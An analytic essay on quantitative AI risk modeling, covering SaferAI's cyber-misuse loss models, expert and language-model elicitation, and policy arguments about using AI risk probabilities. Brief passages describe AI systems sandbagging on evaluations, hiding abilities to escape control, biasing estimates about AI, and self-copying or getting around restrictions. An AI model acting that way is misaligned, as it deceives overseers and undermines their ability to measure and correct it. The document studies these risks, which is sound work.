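Every number in Carlsmith's chain is a judgment. Analysts have more evidence about AI misuse, where a person uses an AI system to do harm, because computer crime existed long before AI systems could help with it and researchers can test how well those systems perform hacking tasks. The most detailed models come from SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

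These models refute the broad claim that nobody models AI risk quantitatively. They do not address Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint, which was about extinction, because they estimate dollars lost per year. They also show how much judgment remains when some inputs are measured.

### Six steps from a scenario to a yearly loss

The analysts first chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. One set of lists gave 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they kept nine that were realistic, mostly had precedents and seemed likely to change with AI. These range from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

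The second step splits each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of completing each stage of an attack, such as getting into a network and moving through it, because the attack succeeds only if every stage does. The stages come from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' objectives.

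Third, the analysts estimate each factor for a "baseline" world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Fourth, they choose benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, to indicate what an AI system can do. The cyber models use Cybench, which has 40 problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.

Fifth, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They give the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, and state how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. Finally, the analysts fit a distribution to each answer and run a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values.

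In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $500,000, so the expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the expected loss rises to about $101 million, roughly five times as much, because the factors are multiplied together.

The product covers only the routes to harm that the analysts listed. Networks of this kind normally include a "leak" term for causes outside the model, which serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero for simplicity, although they acknowledge that they have not included every path.

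### Baselines from thin records

The baseline is the part of the model that comes closest to a direct count, but criminals do not report their failed attacks, and many victims do not disclose attacks because they want to protect their reputations. Data on how often each stage of an attack succeeds are rare, and sources differ widely on the same statistic. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues filled the gaps with case studies and had an expert review each model.

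The team tested whether such a review catches errors by giving one expert a scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and warning him that some values might be false. He suggested 60% for a best guess they had raised from 50% to 85%. He thought another, which they had raised from 70% to 90%, was a little high. They had cut the third from 90% to 25%, and he did not expect that stage to be much of an obstacle.

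Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works, at least for cyberattacks. The expert objected to all three values, but he was a single reviewer looking for mistakes, and the changes were large. Errors too small for him to notice could still matter. For example, raising the chance of success at each of six stages from 50% to 60% would roughly triple the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

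The written reasons for the values are more troubling, because the team cited the same statistic about security alerts to support both the genuine 50% and the false 85% for the first stage. Checking that statistic would not tell a reader which probability to believe. The genuine figure is therefore mostly a judged input, even though it has a source.

### One probability from benchmark to output

In an earlier pilot study of the method, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked how likely a criminal group attacking a large company was to succeed in developing and deploying malicious software.

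The measured input is a result from Cybench, a benchmark that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each problem. At the time of the study, leading AI systems reliably solved most of the problems that had taken the fastest team up to 32 minutes. But nobody had measured how often criminals succeed with the help of such a system, so the researchers asked cybersecurity specialists to estimate this.

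They chose five problems and, for each, asked specialists to estimate the group's chance of success if that were the hardest problem the AI system could reliably solve. They told the specialists that the chance without AI was 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study. The specialists worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per problem to read about it, make an estimate, discuss it and revise. The table shows the averages of their published final answers.

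| Fastest human time for the hardest problem the AI solves | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

The groups initially agreed but ended with very different views, even though they had the same information about the benchmark. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI system that solved hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that the same ability would help only a little, because competition problems are tidy and isolated while real attacks are messy.

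Only five specialists' answers remained for the hardest problem, after some people left early and the researchers excluded two who had misread the question. Three of the five said 70% or 75%, and two said 38%. The average was 58%, but nobody gave an answer close to that. With so few people, the split could also be partly due to who happened to be in which group.

| Step | Result | Kind of input |
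|---|---|---|
| Test an AI system on the benchmark | It solves most problems up to 32 minutes | Measured |
| Choose problems to ask about | 5 of 40 | Judged |
| Estimate success without AI | 25% | Judged by forecasters |
| Estimate success with an AI that solves the hardest of the five | 72% or 38% | Judged by specialists |
| Fill in values between the five problems | A fitted curve | Statistical model of judged values |
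| Work out the effect on the expected loss | 2.9 or 1.5 times the baseline | Calculated from judged values |

The last row assumes that AI changes nothing else in the scenario. A more accurate benchmark score would not narrow the gap between 2.9 and 1.5, because the specialists disagreed about what a score means. Murray and colleagues draw a similar lesson and recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a realistic task with and without AI. Such a study would measure part of what the specialists had to estimate from the score, though someone would still have to judge how closely the participants resembled criminals.

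This problem extends beyond the pilot. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, divide the available evidence into experiments, historical records and expert estimates. Benchmarks, a type of experiment, indicate whether an AI system has an ability, but not how often people will use it or how much harm will follow. Historical records often omit whether the attackers used AI. Experts can estimate what is missing, but they need experiments and records to calibrate their estimates, so all three sources tend to be weak on the same questions.

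### What the nine models estimate

The full cyber study used a human panel for only one of its nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten factors and each benchmark had five chosen tasks, so each specialist had to give 50 best guesses with ranges, then revise them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers got estimates from a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they instructed to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

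In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher than the baseline if attackers had the best AI available in October 2025, and higher still if they had an AI system that could solve all the chosen benchmark tasks. With the October 2025 AI, the estimated loss increased most for fraudulent emails from amateurs. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

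The other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, had lower estimated risk with AI than without it. The language model's output attributed this to AI tools causing friction and possibly misleading skilled attackers. However, the prompt SaferAI published with its method includes the statement that errors by an AI assistant make failure more likely. If the team used similar wording here, the explanation may partly repeat the prompt.

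The researchers also found a statistical cause. They measured the effect of AI by comparing averages, and the average depends on the whole range as well as on the best guess. For quantities such as the size of a ransom, they used the formula

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline for a ransom, in thousands of dollars, has a lowest value of 2, a best guess of 10 and a highest value of 198, with an average of 40. Suppose also that the language model's estimate with AI has a best guess of 12 and a range of 8 to 16. The average falls by 70%, to 12, even though the best guess rises by 20%, only because the second range has no long upper tail. Murray and colleagues report that the language model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. The decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI makes spies less effective.

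In the ransomware scenario with the human panel, the language model's estimates of the probabilities of success were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage are each 70% lower, the expected loss is 37 times lower. In the study, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

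Both estimators used the same benchmark tasks, so none of that gap can come from the measured input. The dominance claim looks true for the size of AI's effect on losses.

The closer agreement on probabilities is partly to be expected, because a probability cannot exceed 100% and the estimators knew the baseline. If the baseline for a stage is 70% and both estimators expect AI to raise it, their estimates cannot differ by more than 30 percentage points. Estimates of the number of attackers have no similar limit.

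### Whether a language model supplies data, theory or judgment

An estimate from a language model is hard to classify as either a counted or a judged input. One could call it data, since the researchers recorded an output that other people can try to reproduce. But that output is a fact about the language model rather than an observation of an attack, just as an engineer's recorded guess is a fact about the engineer.

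Until someone checks such estimates against the success rates of real attacks, it seems right to grade the language model's 62% as a judged input, even though no person made the judgment. One could also call it the result of a model, like an orbital calculation, but astronomers trust those calculations because they know the assumptions and have checked the predictions many times. Nobody can list the assumptions behind the 62%.

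SaferAI tested the language model and found that it could tell from a description how hard a Cybench problem was. This test compared the model's judgments with known answers, but those answers were not about crime. The model's estimates also generally rose with the AI's ability and responded sensibly to stronger attackers and better defenses. They resembled the estimates of the more cautious of two groups of human experts, but this is weak support because the other group disagreed.

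In the nine-scenario study, the language model sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less, although the prompt specified that this AI could also solve all the easier tasks. Two people in Group A of the pilot made the same mistake, lowering their estimates when they moved from the 42-minute problem to the two-hour one. One of them explained that the longer problem was more tedious and needed less creativity.

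The five invented experts are also a poor substitute for five people. They are the same language model with different instructions, so any error it learned in training is likely to affect all of them. Their answers varied less than the human panel's, which could be because they had better information or because they were less diverse.

A language model has one advantage over people because it can easily answer thousands of calibration questions, while Cooke's method usually uses about ten per expert. Jackson and colleagues mention a benchmark that compares AI and human forecasters, but it does not yet cover the technical questions that matter for AI risk. They also cite work in which language models' answers were biased on poorly documented subjects and differed from one model to another.

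Their deeper worry is circularity, since AI is being used to assess AI. A future system might recognize that its answer will affect how people treat AI and bias the answer accordingly. Estimates of ransomware losses can be checked, at least in part, against actual losses, but where no such check is possible, a biased estimate could go unnoticed.

### Bands, networks and biological risk

Other researchers have responded to the shortage of data by asking for less precision. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues published a version of probabilistic risk assessment for AI in April 2025. Assessors work through the features of an AI system, trace how each could lead to harm, and place the likelihood and severity of the harm in broad bands. As Murray and colleagues summarize it, the likelihood comes from three probabilities:

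P(harm) = P(the ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Bands make agreement easier, because experts who would say 2% and 6% can choose the same band. They also stop readers from taking a figure like 3.7% too seriously. But they do not make the judgment better informed, and multiplying them quickly widens the range. If experts can place each of the three probabilities only within a tenfold band, the product could lie anywhere within a thousandfold range.

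*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which shares several authors with the workshop paper, adds structure instead. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each event has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. SaferAI also uses such a network, but arranges its factors mostly as a chain of stages. The newer proposal includes defensive measures among the causes and is meant to show whether a threat has crossed a limit that should trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

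These networks need a large number of probabilities. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Few of these can be estimated from records, so most would have to come from experts. Jackson and colleagues point out that a standard network also cannot contain loops, so it does not capture attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Singpurwalla found much the same weakness in the American bioterrorism assessment.

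Luca Righetti and John Halstead have estimated how much hypothetical test results should change the probability of a catastrophe. One of their questions, which Murray and colleagues quote, is how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone attacker would become if AI enabled another 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

This approach usefully separates measurement from judgment. A trial with volunteers could measure something close to the 10 points, but not how many people want to start an epidemic or how many of them would go through with it. The rarity of such attacks puts an upper limit on the number who would, as accident-free years do on the risk of a reactor accident, but that limit holds only if AI has not yet changed what attackers can do.

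### Stages that succeed together

Most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others, because its abilities tend to improve together.

Suppose an attack has six stages. An analyst thinks that, with AI, each stage will succeed either 50% or 90% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely.

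| | Average chance that the attack succeeds | Probability that the chance is above one half |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage's value is independent of the others | 12% | 1.6% |
| All six stages have the same value | 27% | 50% |

The range for each stage is the same in both rows. Treating the stages as independent makes the dangerous case, in which AI helps with every stage, look very unlikely.

The SaferAI models avoid part of this problem. All their estimates depend on benchmark performance, which captures some of the correlation between stages. Each run of the simulation also takes every factor from one expert, so an expert who expects AI to help at every stage contributes high values throughout. But the simulation still samples that expert's uncertainty about each factor separately. A specialist who is unsure whether Cybench results matter in practice should be unsure about many stages for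 the same reason, and separate sampling will tend to average this shared doubt away. The models also do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues expect easier attacks to attract more people.

A shared cause could also distort the measurements. Testers may not try hard enough to bring out what an AI system can do, or the system may deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would lower every estimate that depends on the tests. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility would outweigh every other parameter if analysts modeled it explicitly.

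Ten factors form 45 pairs, and hardly any data exist on how the factors in a pair vary together. An analyst who added the missing connections would therefore be replacing an unrealistic assumption with up to 45 more inputs based on judgment. The workshop participants leaned instead toward running several different models and comparing them. If the models disagree about the size of the loss but agree on which defense would prevent the most damage, a decision maker can still use them to choose a defense. This is a good argument unless the models share a benchmark and the same few specialists.

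Jackson and colleagues also mention weather forecasting, where analysts combine models and give more weight to those with better track records. A weather model builds a track record within weeks. Models of AI misuse don't build one that quickly, so experts would have to choose the weights.

### Comparing the models with actual losses

Cyberattacks happen every day, so these models ought to be easier to check than Carlsmith's chain. Murray and colleagues write that a model needs a review if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent yearly figures show no rise. One of their ransomware models predicts that each attacker will carry out substantially more attacks once AI systems can solve the BountyBench tasks, and they think security companies could see the change.

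The comparison is indirect because the cyber models assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI, unrestricted by safeguards. Suppose a model correctly predicts that losses will rise tenfold under those conditions, but only one attacker in ten uses AI. Losses would then rise to 1.9 times the baseline (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10). An analyst who saw a factor of 1.9 could not tell whether the model was right and few attackers had adopted AI, or whether they all had and the model was wrong by a factor of about five. Better defenses would also reduce losses, making the cause even harder to identify.

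The loss figures are unreliable too. Workshop participants noted that sources differ widely in their estimates of damage, and public databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI helped anyone find or exploit them. The models also set out to estimate the difference between attacks made with AI and a baseline of attacks made without it. Recent attacks for that baseline will be harder to find as AI becomes a normal part of criminals' work.

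Checking one factor at a time is more promising. The SaferAI team would like to register predictions before an uplift study begins and compare them with its results. If a study found that AI raised the success rate at one stage from 25% to 40%, that would be strong evidence against Group A's estimate of 72%, provided the AI system could solve problems as hard as those the group had in mind. The study would not test the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the quantities on which the human and language-model estimators disagreed most.

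### Why the method is weaker for loss of control

The table places the misuse models beside estimates of catastrophe from loss of control, using the three measures applied earlier to reactors and asteroids.

| Estimate | Strength of knowledge | Uncertainty due to judged inputs | Chance to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber losses without AI | Medium at best | Large, but records limit it | Every year, from incomplete reports |
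| Effect of AI on cyber losses | Weak | Large | Trials of single stages, and trends in attacks |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Weak | Large | Trials of single stages |
| Catastrophe from loss of control | Weak | All of it | Early steps only |

On a strict reading of Flage and colleagues' scheme, even the first row would count as weak, because its data are unreliable. The labels matter less than the last column, because someone who doubts the effect of AI on ransomware can run a trial or wait for next year's figures.

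Murray and colleagues believe that their method also applies to loss of control, since those scenarios involve an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. These elements are enough to draw the diagram but not to fill in the numbers, because the cyber models estimate how much AI changes an existing loss. If AI doubles the success rate of an attack that costs $20 million a year, the new loss is $40 million. Loss of control has no baseline without AI, as they acknowledge, so the analyst has to estimate the whole risk, as Carlsmith did.

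The stages are also less certain for loss of control. Cybercrime analysts can take theirs from a catalogue based on real attacks. Jackson and colleagues report that loss of control has no equivalent catalogue, and that the lack of historical analogues makes it harder to know whether a list of scenarios is nearly complete. Missing accident sequences, the problem that divided the reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study, are therefore a greater concern for loss of control.

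Benchmark scores may also be a worse guide to risk when the AI system itself is the source of danger. A criminal and a competent tester both want the system to perform as well as it can, so a test result is a fair guide to what the criminal will get. But a system trying to escape human control might have reason to hide its abilities during a test, which would make the scores least reliable in the scenarios where they matter most.

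Some measurements could still help. Tests can show whether a system can copy itself to another computer or get around a restriction, and incidents in which systems exceed their instructions could eventually provide counts for the early steps of a scenario. The later steps, in which people fail to regain control and the damage becomes permanent, would remain as dependent on judgment as the corresponding premises in Carlsmith's chain.

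## Whether shared reliance on judgment justifies using AI probabilities in policy

Models of loss of control depend on judgment at nearly every step. Reactor models depend on it too, and governments use them. Someone who wants officials to act on AI probabilities can turn this into an argument:

1. Every risk model rests on judgment.
2. Governments are right to use some risk models, such as those for reactors.
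3. So an estimate's reliance on judgment does not, by itself, rule out using it in policy.

Reliance on judgment does not by itself disqualify an AI estimate. If it did, it would disqualify every estimate, including the ones that governments are right to use. But this conclusion is weak. Making mistakes does not disqualify a driver, since all drivers make them and some deserve a license, but someone who crashes every week should still lose their license. Similarly, an official can accept this argument and still reject an AI estimate because judgment could move it by a factor of a thousand, or because nobody can check it in time.

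A defender could strengthen the second premise by claiming that governments are right to use some estimates that rest mostly on judgment. The NUREG-1150 experts' estimates of when a containment building would fail are a better example than the American bioterrorism assessment, which drew a critical review. If the NRC was right to use those estimates, even heavy dependence on judgment is sometimes acceptable. But the experts were estimating one quantity in a machine whose design they knew, so the defender still has to show that an AI estimate is good enough for the decision it would inform.

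### Reasons a government can give the public

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object partly because they think governments owe citizens an explanation for the probabilities behind their policies. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby need not explain them, because listeners can ignore them, but people cannot ignore a law. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think explanation matters most when a policy is costly and some people bear much more of the cost than others. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download. The companies and users who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative future risk.

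Applied strictly, this principle would rule out too much. The experts who reviewed the Reactor Safety Study could not agree on how much risk it had missed, and the government still had to decide which reactors could run. A more workable standard would require officials to be able to explain where a number came from in enough detail for critics to find its weak points. Carlsmith's report partly meets this standard, because readers can see which premise they reject. It is harder to explain to the public why the premise that alignment is difficult should have a probability of 40% rather than 4%.

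Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on one side. They discuss several reasons why forecasts of extinction from AI might be too high. For example, people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about extinction. They set aside the reasons why forecasts might be too low because, they argue, advocates of restrictive policies rely on high estimates and so must justify them. They would want the same scrutiny of low estimates if people used those to argue for restrictions.

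Nuclear regulation puts the burden of proof on the operator, who has to satisfy safety requirements before running a plant. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that everyone agrees a reactor contains enough radioactive material to kill people, whereas the danger from superintelligent AI is itself in dispute. This answer is reasonable for extinction but less convincing for AI-assisted cyberattacks, because criminals already do this kind of damage and the dispute is over how much AI adds. The burden of proof may therefore belong on different sides for different AI risks.

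### Decisions without a stated probability

Defenders of forecasting reply that officials who refuse to use a probability still act as if they had one. Suppose a policy costs $10 billion, has no other effects, and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. Its expected benefit equals its cost when the probability of catastrophe is

p = cost / (share of risk removed × damage) = $10 billion / (0.1 × $10 trillion) = 1%

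A government that weighs expected costs and benefits and rejects this policy is acting as if the probability were below 1%, even if it never states an estimate.

Apostolakis makes a similar point about engineering, writing that traditional safety analysis also uses probabilities but leaves them unquantified. An engineer adds a backup pump to make a failure less likely without knowing by how much, and a regulator accepts a plant because it poses no "undue risk" without putting a number on that term. Despite its faults, the Reactor Safety Study exposed two unstated assumptions that nuclear experts had not had to defend: that severe core damage was extremely rare and that it was always catastrophic. The study estimated a much higher frequency than they had expected and found that the consequences would not always be catastrophic.

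However, a decision reveals very little about the probability behind it. A government that thinks the risk is 0.9% and one that thinks it is one in a billion would both reject the policy in the example. A government might also reject it for reasons unrelated to probability, such as a belief that it has no right to impose the cost. And writing down a number does not make it reliable. The people who assigned probabilities to the steps in Carlsmith's chain reached overall figures far below 1% and far above it, so a government could not tell from their answers whether the risk was above or below 1%.

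A stated number has advantages over a word, even for an event that can happen only once. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean 1% and another 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that people also interpret numbers very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that this is about a thousand times higher than what they would call techno-optimist. Their own threshold is therefore around 0.015%, which would be hard to convey with adjectives.

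Numbers also make contradictions easier to catch. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of AI catastrophe at one in a million and the probability of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the power grid at 1%. The sceptic adds that such an attack would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 1 in 1,000. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe after it gives 1 in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. If the sceptic had only said that catastrophe was "very unlikely" and that the attack would make them "more worried", nobody could have found the mistake.

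Forecasts of unusual events can be informative, too. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, thirteen days before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, so this example does not refute them. They also support forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on realistic tests or effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on them.

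The strongest argument for using poorly supported probabilities is that governments have to divide money between risks. The estimated chance that an asteroid over 1 km wide will hit Earth, about 1 in 6,400 per century, is well supported, but this does not mean asteroids deserve more money than a risk that could be much larger and is much harder to estimate. A government that paid only for protection against well-measured risks would in effect be treating the probability of all the others as zero.

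### Policies that suit a range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend government policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

An invented example shows what this advice can achieve. A modest policy costs $2 billion, brings $3 billion of other benefits, such as better protection against ordinary hackers, and removes 5% of the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. A strict policy costs $50 billion, has no other benefits and removes half the risk. The expected net benefit of each policy is

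other benefits − cost + p × share of risk removed × damage

| Probability of catastrophe (p) | Modest policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1.05 billion | −$49.5 billion |
| 1% | $6 billion | $0 |
| 10% | $51 billion | $450 billion |

The modest policy is worthwhile in every row, so people who disagree about the risk can all support it. But if the government can choose only one policy, the strict one is better whenever the probability is above about 1.1%. At 10%, choosing the modest policy gives up $399 billion of expected benefit. A government that prefers policies that help even when the risk is negligible can still do too little, although this preference protects it from overreacting.

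A reader made this objection in a comment on the essay, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if forecasts are unreliable, and whether good policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. If restrictions do increase the risk, the strict policy is a mistake at every probability in the table. But the claim that they increase it is also a prediction about an unprecedented situation, and it needs the same kind of support that Narayanan and Kapoor demand from forecasters.

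Another commenter pointed out that a policy decision needs an estimate of what the policy would change, which an overall probability of doom does not provide. Analysts usually estimate asteroid risk as if nobody would try to deflect the asteroid. If they assumed that people would certainly deflect it, the risk would be close to zero, and a careless reader might conclude that deflection was not worth paying for. "No intervention" is much harder to define for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

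A risk forecast can mislead policymakers if it doesn't state which policies it assumes. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk from advanced AI at 2%. One thinks the technology is fairly safe, and the other thinks it is very dangerous but expects governments to impose strict limits in time. An official considering those limits would get opposite advice from them. Asking each forecaster for two probabilities, one with the limits and one without, would help, though both answers would still be judgments.

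### How regulators use estimates that contain judgment

Governments are right to use reactor models partly because they place conditions on that use. Apostolakis writes that nobody should use the results of a risk analysis in a decision until independent experts have reviewed it. He also insists that decisions be "risk-informed" and not "risk-based", meaning that the analysis supplements traditional safety requirements and does not replace them. One such requirement is defense in depth, which means providing several layers of protection so that a single failure does not cause a disaster. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC encouraged wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, but only as far as the methods and data could support it and in a way that complemented defense in depth.

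Apostolakis describes three phases of slow acceptance that he has seen in every industry that adopted these methods. At first, safety engineers are sceptical. Later they begin to act on the bad news in an analysis, such as a way the system could fail that they had missed. They act on the good news, such as a finding that an existing requirement adds cost but hardly any safety, only in the last phase. The American nuclear industry entered the first phase in 1975, and the NRC did not issue guidance for the last one until 1998.

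Regulators therefore accepted risk models as a reason to add protection well before they accepted them as a reason to remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor do the opposite, asking for the most justification from people who want new restrictions. The cost of the protection explains some of this difference. A risk analysis of a chemical weapons incinerator at Tooele, Utah, found that vapor could build up and ignite in an airlock that fed a furnace. Engineers added a vent and limited how long anything could stay in the airlock. These changes were sensible even if the estimated probability was wrong by a factor of ten. An AI company could use a risk model in the same way to decide which safeguard to strengthen first. Halting AI development would be far more expensive, and so would a mistake about the probability used to justify it.

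The conditions that make reactor models useful are also harder to meet for AI. Jackson and colleagues explain that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system could fail. This is a poor assumption for general-purpose AI systems, which people use for open-ended tasks. AI regulators also lack the decades of engineering requirements that nuclear regulators could rely on, so their decisions would have to depend more on estimated probabilities.

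Peer review helps less when there is little evidence to review. The reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study could show that its treatment of control rods was arbitrary, and NRC staff could offer a better estimate based on a real incident. Carlsmith's reviewers could also identify weak steps, but they had no comparable incident to draw on, and their overall probabilities differed widely. An official reading those reviews would learn how uncertain the estimate was, but not which figure to use.

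### When the analyst is not the decision maker

In textbook decision theory, the person who judges the probabilities also makes the decision. Flage and colleagues think a single subjective probability can be enough in that case, because the decision maker knows what it is based on. But usually an analyst produces the estimate and somebody else acts on it, often a politician with no training in the subject.

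Because of this separation, Flage and colleagues ask for the background knowledge K beside the probability. Even when that knowledge is poor, they recommend an exact probability, with an explicit account of how important and how well supported the assumptions are. This answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint, because the official could give the public an explanation, even if it were only that the evidence is thin. But reporting that the evidence is thin does not improve it, and the official would still have to decide whether it justifies the policy.

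The EU's rules for AI companies put some of these ideas into practice. Companies that sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to modeling each systemic risk they identify and estimating its probability and severity. They agree to proceed with an AI model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, after allowing a safety margin for the uncertainty in their assessment. They must also report their assumptions and justify their conclusion to regulators. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of part of the code, includes a statement from the lead drafters that they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties.

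The code requires methods that are at least "state of the art". Its glossary defines this term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", although Jackson and colleagues object that the code does not define it. The definition does not specify any method of risk modeling. The glossary defines best practice as what AI companies accept as the best methods, which gives little guidance while there is no consensus on them.

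A company can also comply without stating a numerical probability, because the European Commission allows verbal estimates, such as a risk score of "moderate" or a probability of "unlikely" combined with a "high" impact. Verbal estimates avoid false precision, but they bring back the problem that readers will interpret "unlikely" differently. The code's main limits on risk are levels of AI capability, which companies can test more directly than the probability of a catastrophe. Companies must also estimate when they will reach the next level, and they may use forecasts similar to the milestone forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor support.

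The code differs from their position on the burden of proof. Its signatories recognize the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, and the company has to argue that the risk is acceptable even if no critic has proved otherwise.

### Belief and plausibility

Officials could also ask for the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends this approach. He uses two measures from evidence theory, a mathematical alternative to probability. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and "plausibility" is what remains after subtracting the strength of the evidence against it. (Belief in this technical sense is not the same as the degree of belief that a probability expresses.)

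In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6 because only one side definitely has a star, while plausibility is 4/6 because only two sides definitely lack one. The gap comes from the three sides you have not seen.

If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. This assumes that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones. If you instead gave each unseen side an even chance of having a star, you would say 5/12, or about 42%. The die gives no reason to prefer either assumption, and the range from 1/6 to 4/6 shows how much the choice could matter.

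For AI, Lohn would have experts divide their assessment into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I), with the three adding up to 1. Then

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N)

The table gives four of his hypothetical assessments. The last two use the probabilities of extinction by 2100 from an earlier study of a group of sceptics and a group concerned about AI.

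| Assessment | C | N | I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with great ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| Sceptical group | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50.05% |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 0.05% | 99.85% |

The first two experts would both say "25%", although one claims to know everything relevant and the other almost nothing. The two groups' probabilities differ by a factor of 250, yet the groups could have the same belief in a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the groups for these figures, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that they also disagree about the evidence for a catastrophe. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the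 evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

The questions are useful, but evidence theory's numbers are hard to interpret. A probability of 30% has a clear meaning because a person can compare it with a draw from an urn. Flage and colleagues complain that a "degree of belief" lacks an equally clear interpretation. Glenn Shafer, one of the theory's founders, suggested that a belief of 0.8 means the evidence is as strong as the word of a witness who has an 80% chance of being reliable. This works in a courtroom, where one can ask how often such witnesses are right. It is much less clear what it would mean for the evidence of AI catastrophe to be as strong as the word of a witness who is reliable one time in a thousand.

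Lohn warns that when experts contradict each other, as they usually do about AI, belief and plausibility may not be the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities, though treating them that way would be simpler. Flage and colleagues add that someone who finds it arbitrary to choose one number may find choosing two just as arbitrary.

Another difficulty is that the result can depend on the rule used to combine the experts' assessments. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, the combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If both assign it to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives a belief and plausibility of 4.2%, while another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that no rule is always best and that some lead to strange results. He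 also describes belief and plausibility, like probability, as attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and defends them mainly as a better way to communicate.

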